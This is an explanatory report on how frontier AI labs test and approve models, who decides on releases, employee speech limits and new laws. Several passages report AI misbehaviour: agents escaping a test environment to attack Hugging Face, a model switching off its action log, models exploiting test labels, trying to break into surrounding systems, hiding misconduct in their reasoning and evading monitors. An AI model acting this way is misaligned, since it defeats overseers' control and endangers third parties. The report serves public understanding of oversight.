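# Safety review, safety teams and limits on employee speech at AI labs

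## Why does AI safety depend on what happens inside the companies?

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. The companies relevant here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Before any of them releases a new model, its own employees test whether the model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Its own executives then decide whether the results are good enough, mostly without the kind of regulatory approval a drug maker needs before selling a new medicine.

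Public safety therefore depends partly on how many people the company assigns to testing, how many days they get, whether anyone with authority reads their report, and what the testers may tell an official or a journalist afterwards.

### From training to release

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights. During pre-training, which can take months, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers as the model processes huge amounts of text and code, and the model develops its general abilities. In post-training, engineers train it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. They save copies along the way, called checkpoints, so testers can start before the model is finished.

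Testers want to know what a model can do when pushed hard, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them (red-teaming). OpenAI (2024) reported that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o, and that weaknesses in earlier checkpoints had guided the tests for later ones. OpenAI also arranged outside tests of GPT-5's capacity to work alone for long stretches, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. Outside testers may see a model more than once. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given them both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of its model o3.

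A company's own engineers may use a model every day well before its launch, a practice called internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from the companies' own publications. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic's staff widely used the model Mythos late in its development, and the company estimated that the preview version made them four times as productive on average. A manager who takes such a tool away slows down the whole company, which is one reason it is hard to order a stop at this stage.

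Managers can intervene at several points in a model's development and release. They can postpone a training run or halt one that is going badly. They can cut a checkpoint off from the internet and the company's own systems, or let colleagues use it only for certain tasks. They can add safeguards before launch, or delay or cancel the release. After launch, a company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights people have already downloaded. The people who find the problems do not necessarily hold any of these powers. At OpenAI, according to the company's 2024 account, an internal advisory group reviewed the test reports and made a recommendation, company leadership made the final decision, and the board provided oversight.

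Much of the companies' published safety policy focuses on the moment just before launch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, criticised this focus in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It argued that testing before sale suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but an AI model can do damage while it is still inside the company.

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. It cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only when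 Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models.

No court has tested these allegations. In a statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI does not deny the attack, which it had earlier called a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Whoever is at fault, the attack happened while the models were still being tested, so even the strictest decision on launch day would have come too late to prevent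 it.

Internal use also shapes what the public gets later. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that when a company uses its best models to speed up its research, choices that no outsider can examine determine which models exist next year, and how soon.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can judge a frontier model mainly from three sources. The first is the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what must happen if a model has them. The second is the system card, a report on a particular model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The third is the model itself, which anyone with an account can probe. Probing is useful because companies often fix problems once users have exposed them, but users can't do it until the model is released.

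Staff can see much more than outsiders. They can use the unreleased models and read the raw test results, including runs left out of the system card. They know how long the tests lasted and who asked for more time. They may also know that a colleague objected and was overruled by somebody senior, which a company has little reason to publish. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made the general point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities, the adequacy of their protective measures and the levels of risk, with only weak duties to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society.

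The signatories were arguing for a cause, and the law has changed a little since. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used, including in the development of other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies which facts about internal deployment a company should make public. Their list of what developers should disclose includes how long models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to train a model to fool the systems that monitor it.

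It is hard to measure how much difference inside knowledge makes, but METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer one recent comparison. For a 2025 review, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A year later it had even more material, including a private version of the company's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A reader with only the public version would have found it hard to check either judgement.

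### How review, standing and speech connect

Suppose a company is two weeks from a fixed launch date, and a tester is running the launch candidate through long programming tasks. In 3 per cent of runs, the model switches off the log that records its actions. If the tester has enough computing power for only 20 runs, the chance that she never sees this behaviour is 0.97 to the 20th power, or about 54 per cent. With 200 runs, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. Whether the company has a finding to discuss therefore depends first on how many processors and days it gave her.

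Suppose she gets her 200 runs, counts six cases and writes them up. Her manager recommends a three-week delay to find the cause. The head of product answers that a monitoring program will catch the behaviour, the chief executive agrees, and the company releases the model on time. Nobody has tested the monitor on this behaviour, and the manager did not have the rank to insist on a test. The chief executive may still be right, since testers can be too cautious and a good monitor might be enough.

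The system card published on launch day includes a line about rare interference with logging, mitigated by monitoring. The line is accurate, but it omits that the review team had asked for more time and that the monitor was untested. Perhaps ten people know this, and the public will find out only if one of them is allowed to talk and dares to.

Any of these steps can fail while the others work. If the company had cut the testing team in half the month before, there might have been no finding. If the tester had reported to the head of product, he might not have passed on her write-up. Even with plenty of staff and a respected manager, a contract could have kept the overruled objection inside the company. Fixing only one step doesn't help much either, since a legal right to speak is of little use to a tester who could do only 20 runs and found nothing. The last step probably also affects the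 earlier ones, because an executive who knows that an objection may become public has more reason to listen to it.

### Contracts and equity

Two easily confused kinds of contract can keep the tester quiet. A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids her from revealing company information, whether or not it is flattering. A non-disparagement clause forbids her from criticising the company, even if her facts are true and already public.

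Saying "Our next model finishes training in March" would breach a confidentiality agreement but not a non-disparagement clause, because it reveals a plan without criticising anyone. Calling the company reckless for publishing its system card three weeks after the launch would breach only the non-disparagement clause, because the dates are public. If the tester said what she wants to say, that the company was wrong to launch over her team's objection, she could breach both.

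The *Right to Warn* signatories wanted companies to drop any ban on risk-related criticism, but they accepted some limits on disclosing confidential information. They agreed that trade secrets need protection, and that employees should first raise a concern through an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, once such a channel exists. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to go to the public.

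Money gives these contracts much of their force. Technology companies pay many employees partly in equity, meaning shares or rights that can turn into shares. This saves a young company cash and helps it attract researchers whom richer rivals want to hire. It also gives those researchers a reason to stay, because equity vests, which means they earn it in instalments. Under a typical arrangement, an employee who is granted 4,000 shares over four years and leaves after two years keeps 2,000 and loses the rest.

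How easily an employee can sell vested equity depends on the company. Shares in Microsoft, Meta or Google's parent company trade on a stock exchange, so their owner can usually sell them within days. Shares in a private company do not, so their owner may have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors or the company itself buy equity from its holders. The company generally has a large say in when a tender offer takes place and who may sell. An employee can therefore hold valuable shares for years and still depend on the company's goodwill to turn them into money for a house.

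An employee whose public warning delays a launch may lower the value of her own savings and her colleagues' savings, even if nobody threatens her. A company can also threaten people who might speak out. OpenAI's exit agreements made departing staff choose between promising not to disparage the company and risking the loss of their vested equity, according to a Vox investigation cited in Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* (2024).

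### The case for secrecy, and where it runs out

Companies have good reasons to keep much of this information private. Some of it "could be useful to malicious actors" or is commercially sensitive, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The weights are the plainest example, because a thief who copies them has the model without the cost of training it and can try to strip out its refusals. Training methods are also worth stealing, and OpenAI said publicly in 2024 that it gave access to its most valuable algorithmic secrets only to staff who needed them.

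Companies also need to keep security flaws secret, at least until they are fixed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Disclosing them early would have helped attackers, and possibly also a model trying to escape its monitors. Charnock and colleagues also worry that if one company revealed it was shifting much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel compelled to speed up.

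These are reasons to protect code, weights, plans and unrepaired flaws, but not obviously to conceal the fact that a review team advised a delay. A company could argue, with some justification, that reviewers give franker advice when it stays private. But a rule that protects frank advice also protects embarrassing decisions, and an outsider cannot tell which it is protecting. Charnock and colleagues, who believe that most risks of disclosure are manageable, concede that some worries about reputation will remain whatever the arrangement. They propose giving the public summaries and sharing the sensitive details with regulators and trusted outside evaluators through secure channels.

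Both halves of that remedy are now being tested. On the regulators' side, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office.

AI companies have moved further on giving access to outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without prior approval, subject to redactions in areas such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model design, CNA reported in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026). In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR,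 Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, these can cover checkpoints, source code, training data and talks with OpenAI's engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026).

The OpenAI agreements limit what outside assessors can examine and publish. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), objected that the projects are short, that assessors get far less access than employees, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also quoted the terms that Apollo Research had made public. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what its staff learn in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI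 declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Under those terms, if the invented tester told an assessor that executives had overruled her team, the assessor would still need the company's confirmation, or evidence from elsewhere, before publishing it.

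## Who decides whether a model is safe enough to release?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) studies the test results and advises him, and the board can reverse his decision. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), assigns these roles. The other five companies have different procedures, though executives make the final decision at most of them too.

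OpenAI limits the framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three abilities that could cause such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. For each ability it sets two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes a known kind of attack much easier, for instance by giving a novice real help in making a known pathogen. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a new pathogen.

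The thresholds determine when OpenAI must have protections ready. A High model needs safeguards before release and tight security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model.

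OpenAI released its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Because Astra crossed the highest threshold, it went through every stage of the process.

### How OpenAI tested Astra

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. They decide in advance what score, called an indicative threshold, would mean that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. If the scores are inconclusive, the SAG can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack by human experts or a study in a real laboratory. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

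The scores depend on choices that an outsider might not notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests for High ability in biology. One of them has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory know-how, with a threshold of 80 per cent. Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, but it had refused many questions. Because a refusal can hide knowledge, OpenAI also calculated the score with every refusal counted as a correct answer, which gave 90 per cent. With refusals counted this way, Astra exceeded the threshold in three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

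OpenAI had to create most of its measures of Critical ability in biology. It introduced three new tests built on unpublished laboratory data, and conceded that it was difficult to choose a threshold for any of them. To set the thresholds, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, among other things. In one test, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function, and it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. It also stayed below the threshold in the other Critical tests. OpenAI retired an older test, partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a label containing "single_true" in the test software that each question had one right answer.

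Cybersecurity was harder to judge. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, but it had probably seen some of them in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a newer set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts then had the model attack a real browser and a real operating system in a laboratory, supervising it without giving it ideas. It broke into a build of the browser in 29 hours and needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

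Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results when it tested the models on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI decided that Astra met this definition, though a sceptic could argue that one browser and one operating system aren't many, and point to Irregular's results. The framework allows this decision because OpenAI treats the scores as evidence for an overall judgement, not as decisive on their own. The company chose the label that imposed more duties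 on it, but it could use the same freedom to choose the milder one in another close case.

### What the SAG can recommend

OpenAI set up the SAG in the first version of the framework, in December 2023. It gave the technical work to a Preparedness team and told that team to send the SAG regular reports. The press has since reported that the team no longer exists. Today OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or his delegate) appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs.

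OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) uses the test results in a Capabilities Report to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or needs further study. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists how the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each harm, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI tells the group to keep its demands as targeted as possible and to minimize disruption.

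The SAG does have the final say on whether the framework covers an unclear case. This power is narrow but matters, because an update to an existing model might not need these reports if nobody thinks it adds a new danger.

OpenAI published a summary of Astra's Safeguards Report in the system card but keeps the full report internal because parts of it could help attackers. OpenAI had to guard against hackers using the model and against the model attacking something on its own initiative. To deal with hackers, it trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of such requests in the company's cyber tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

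OpenAI tested whether the model would attack on its own by giving it very hard hacking exercises and watching whether it tried to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol tried in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

Other results were less reassuring. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol had and is less likely to reveal misconduct there. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The monitor for customers runs while the model is working, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's caveats and noted that a lack of observed failures does not show the model is reliable in every setting.

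OpenAI had to decide whether better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring. It writes that the internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI doesn't quote the recommendation in that passage or say whether anyone disagreed.

### The final decision and the board

Leadership can reject the SAG's advice or decide without waiting for it. The framework says explicitly that the SAG cannot "filibuster". The chief executive or his delegate makes every final decision on release, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and decides how much money and staff the safeguards get.

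For Astra these decisions took less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability. On 1 September it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, and two days later it published the system card and began the launch. In between, it held back parts of the model's training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause at the Critical threshold.

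However, OpenAI had published no detailed standard for a Critical model before the decision of 1 September. The 2025 version of the framework gives examples of good safeguards for High models only, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described a revision as something the company would do. To check the decision, the public had only the general test that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI's own account of why Astra met that test.

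The board and its Safety and Security Committee sit above the chief executive. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, and OpenAI (2025) described its task as overseeing major releases. In September 2024 the company added that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Under the framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These powers are stronger than the SAG's, and the chief executive doesn't formally control the people who hold them. But the framework doesn't require the committee to vote before a launch, and the committee's members depend largely on what leadership tells them unless they ask for more.

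OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing a model, as well as the safeguards for any model above the High threshold. It may shorten or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. It does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation, although employees may ask for a summary. Staff could therefore learn that leadership had overruled the SAG, but outsiders cannot count how often this has happened.

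### What OpenAI's 2026 framework changed

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The new document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new one. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the older document's appendix for who decides about a release, so the chief executive's role stayed the same.

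The new framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025, on the ground that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI has not yet set risk levels for manipulation, and thinks that monitoring how people use a model after release may work better than testing beforehand.

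OpenAI must now also document why it considers a model's risk acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer hold. For its most capable models in the EU, it checks every six months whether each model's report needs an update. If it makes a material change to the new framework, it must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU, is responsible for following the EU code of practice, and its board also gained a formal role overseeing the risks for EU purposes. The document doesn't explain what happens if the Irish directors and the chief executive disagree about a launch.

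*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is OpenAI's most recent account of its process. It divides the safeguards by stage: closed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once customers have the model. OpenAI describes a safety review before each stage and writes that the resulting determinations may be reviewed with the SAG. "May" sounds weaker than the 2025 rule, under which the SAG assesses every release that falls under the framework, but it could be loose wording in a public summary and isn't enough to conclude that the rule has changed.

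### How the other five companies decide

By August 2025, all six companies had policies with capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies differ more in what they say about who acts on the results.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making sure that the company follows it. Under the 2025 version, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether Anthropic could deploy it. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members own no shares in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The chief executive therefore did not make the decision alone, although the officer also works for the company.

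Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain the company's plans for future safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models. METR reviews those reports, and METR employees now work inside the company. Together, these arrangements give Anthropic a closer outside check than the other companies' 2025 policies required.

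When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds, staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the 2025 framework, an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The body's role is closer to approval than to advice, although its members work for Google.

Microsoft's 2025 framework leaves the final decision to the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates. The recommendation they receive must include an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership group decides after staff from several fields have reviewed the risks.

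xAI leaned more heavily than most companies on benchmark scores, as METR noted. In August 2025, for example, it required that its model answer fewer than one in 20 requests for dangerous information. A fixed number leaves less room for an executive under pressure to talk himself into a launch. On the other hand, the company writes the questions, and a model can pass a test of refusals and still be dangerous in some way that nobody thought to test.

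The table lists the powers written into the companies' safety policies. The roles come from the 2025 versions, except for OpenAI's, and Anthropic's newer outside checks are added. Any company's board can in principle overrule its managers, whatever the safety policy says.

| Company | Who tests | Who advises | Who decides | Who can veto | Do outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Own staff, plus outside testers for some models | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | Board | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
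| Anthropic | Own staff | Internal reviewers and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer, by withholding approval | METR reviews Risk Reports and has staff inside the company |
| Google DeepMind | Own staff | Authors of the safety case | Internal governance body | The same body | At the company's discretion |
| Meta | Own staff | Reviewers from several fields | Leadership group | The same group | At the company's discretion |
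| Microsoft | Own staff | Authors of the risk assessment | Executives for AI governance or delegates | The same executives | At the company's discretion |
| xAI | Own staff | Employees responsible for particular risks | No clear assignment | No clear assignment | At the company's discretion |

### Should the chief executive have the last word?

One objection to OpenAI's arrangement is that the chief executive also has to raise money, keep customers and stay ahead of rivals, and each of these gives him a reason to launch. He also appoints the SAG members who advise him on safety, and a member who keeps objecting may not be reappointed when her one-year term ends. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but members could still worry about it. He could also release a model against the SAG's advice without telling the public about that advice.

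The argument for letting one person decide is that somebody has to, and one person is easier to hold responsible than a committee. When eight people share a decision, each of them can say afterwards that the others were in favour. A group with a veto could also block a useful product for months without bearing the consequences. Delay can do harm because Astra, though it can help attackers, can also find and repair flaws before attackers do. OpenAI makes a related point when it says it expects its own safeguards to slow down some legitimate security work.

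This is a good argument for having one person make the decision, but not for making that person responsible for revenue too, or for letting him decide without any check. For example, the SAG could be allowed to delay a release by 30 days, after which the chief executive could release the model if he published his reasons. He would still be the one accountable person, and would be more accountable than he is now, because the public would know that he had overruled his advisers. A delay can do harm if a model is urgently needed for defence, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies. But a delay would usually do less harm than a bad release, especially of an open-weight model, which a company cannot take back.

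The board is already supposed to provide some of this. Whether it does depends on how often the committee reviews a decision before launch, how much information it sees, and whether it has ever said no. OpenAI's rules allow the committee to be closely involved or hardly involved at all.

Astra is some evidence in favour of the present system. OpenAI's leaders accepted a label that obliged them to do more, delayed parts of the work and limited access to the most dangerous abilities. But they did so within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, when the company had a strong reason to appear careful. A better test would be a model that worried the SAG when nobody outside the company was paying attention.

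### When a rival is less careful

A company may feel that its own caution achieves little if a competitor has already released something just as dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must then judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

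Fortune (2025) took this clause to mean that OpenAI might release even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It also reported that the revision had divided experts, some of whom praised the company for publishing its rules at all. The clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires, but it still has to keep some. If those requirements are what prevent a dangerous model from being released, though, relaxing them can have the effect Fortune described.

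The reasoning behind the clause holds up for one company, but not for several at once. Suppose a rival's careless release raises the yearly chance of a major attack from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. If OpenAI then releases a similar model with weaker safeguards than it had planned, the chance might rise to 5.2 per cent, which someone could fairly call a small increase. But if five companies reason the same way, together they add a full percentage point, and each can still say that it hardly changed anything. The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival doesn't solve this, because each company only has to be more careful than the least careful one.

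When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers how much risk other companies' models already create. OpenAI has to announce a formal reduction in its requirements, but it has not promised to announce when rivals' models influence an ordinary assessment. The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no clause on rivals. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, though OpenAI also decides what counts as acceptable.

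Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped an earlier promise to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will shape the technology, and the world may end up less safe.

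That could well be true, and a pledge that a company would break under pressure isn't worth much. But Anthropic's condition is looser than OpenAI's. OpenAI has to point to a specific release by a rival, while Anthropic only needs to be in a close race, which has been normal in the industry for years. Outsiders also can't easily measure how large Anthropic's lead is. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its 2025 framework that its use of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

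If each company's caution depends on the others', only a common rule can help. OpenAI has come round to a similar view. *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company proposed requiring all leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies do not suffer commercially. OpenAI's first criterion would be whether developers can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. By that standard, Astra's growing ability to evade monitors would matter a good deal.

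### What the law requires of internal review

California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies in full to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risks, how they review those assessments before deciding to deploy a model, and whether they use outside evaluators. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A separate part of the law protects whistleblowers.

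SB 53 affects internal review mainly by letting the state enforce a company's published promises. Companies still set their own thresholds and choose who makes the decision, and no official has to approve a release. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the law, so it could face a penalty as well as criticism if it deployed a model in breach of that document. Vague promises carry less risk of a penalty than precise ones, so the law gives companies an incentive to be vague, which works against its aim of transparency.

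In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* called for changes to SB 53 that would require monitoring of frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These changes would cover the period before release, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped.

The European Union's AI Act requires more of companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to decide in advance which risks they will accept, to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and to bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies. Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to obey the Act.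 Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This power is the closest thing to an outside veto that these companies face, although the Office doesn't license models before release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety rules, and gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Illinois will add audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the reports reached the right people. At OpenAI, that could include checking whether leadership released a model before the SAG had seen the evidence. But if auditors judge a company only against its own rules, a company with weak rules can pass.

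In September 2026, leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. Microsoft did not sign. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

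## Does safety review hold when a release is urgent?

Between 2022 and 2025, safety review often did not hold when a release was urgent, as far as outsiders can tell. Reporters, and in one case a former executive under oath, have described reviews that a company skipped, squeezed into a week or documented only after the launch. The record for 2026 is more mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work several times, and OpenAI cancelled a planned model release. But most of these stops came after AI agents had already broken into computers outside the company.

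### Two disputes about safety boards

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release or their use in a product. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, and Microsoft writes that they reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 on the public in India in 2022 without the board's approval, according to an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises their findings, reports that Microsoft ran the test through its Bing search engine without telling users and against OpenAI's advice. Farrow and Marantz published in April 2026, more than three years after the test, but they drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.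 In early 2023, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had tested a chatbot codenamed "Sidney" there the previous November, and that users had already complained about it. This earlier report supports the claim that a test took place, but not the claim about the board.

Microsoft's statement and The New Yorker's account can both be true. The board may have reviewed GPT-4 after people in India had used it but before its official launch in 2023. A rule that requires review "before release" doesn't cover a trial on the public if the company doesn't count the trial as a release.

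The other dispute produced sworn testimony. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. She also complained more broadly that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports.

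Murati gave her name, held one of the most senior posts in the company and risked prosecution if she lied, so her evidence carries more weight than an anonymous quotation. However, she now runs a competing company, and her testimony about what Altman told her doesn't establish whether the model was released without review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made what looks like a stronger version of the same accusation, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit boards, said that no board could accept such conduct, but Piedmont Exedra notes that he was only assuming Molo's facts were true.

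Altman also testified, and told the court that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. Musk's lawyers spent much of the cross-examination on Altman's honesty, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. Because those claims concerned OpenAI's mission and its turn to profit, the verdict doesn't settle what the lawyers had said about the safety board.

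### One week for GPT-4o

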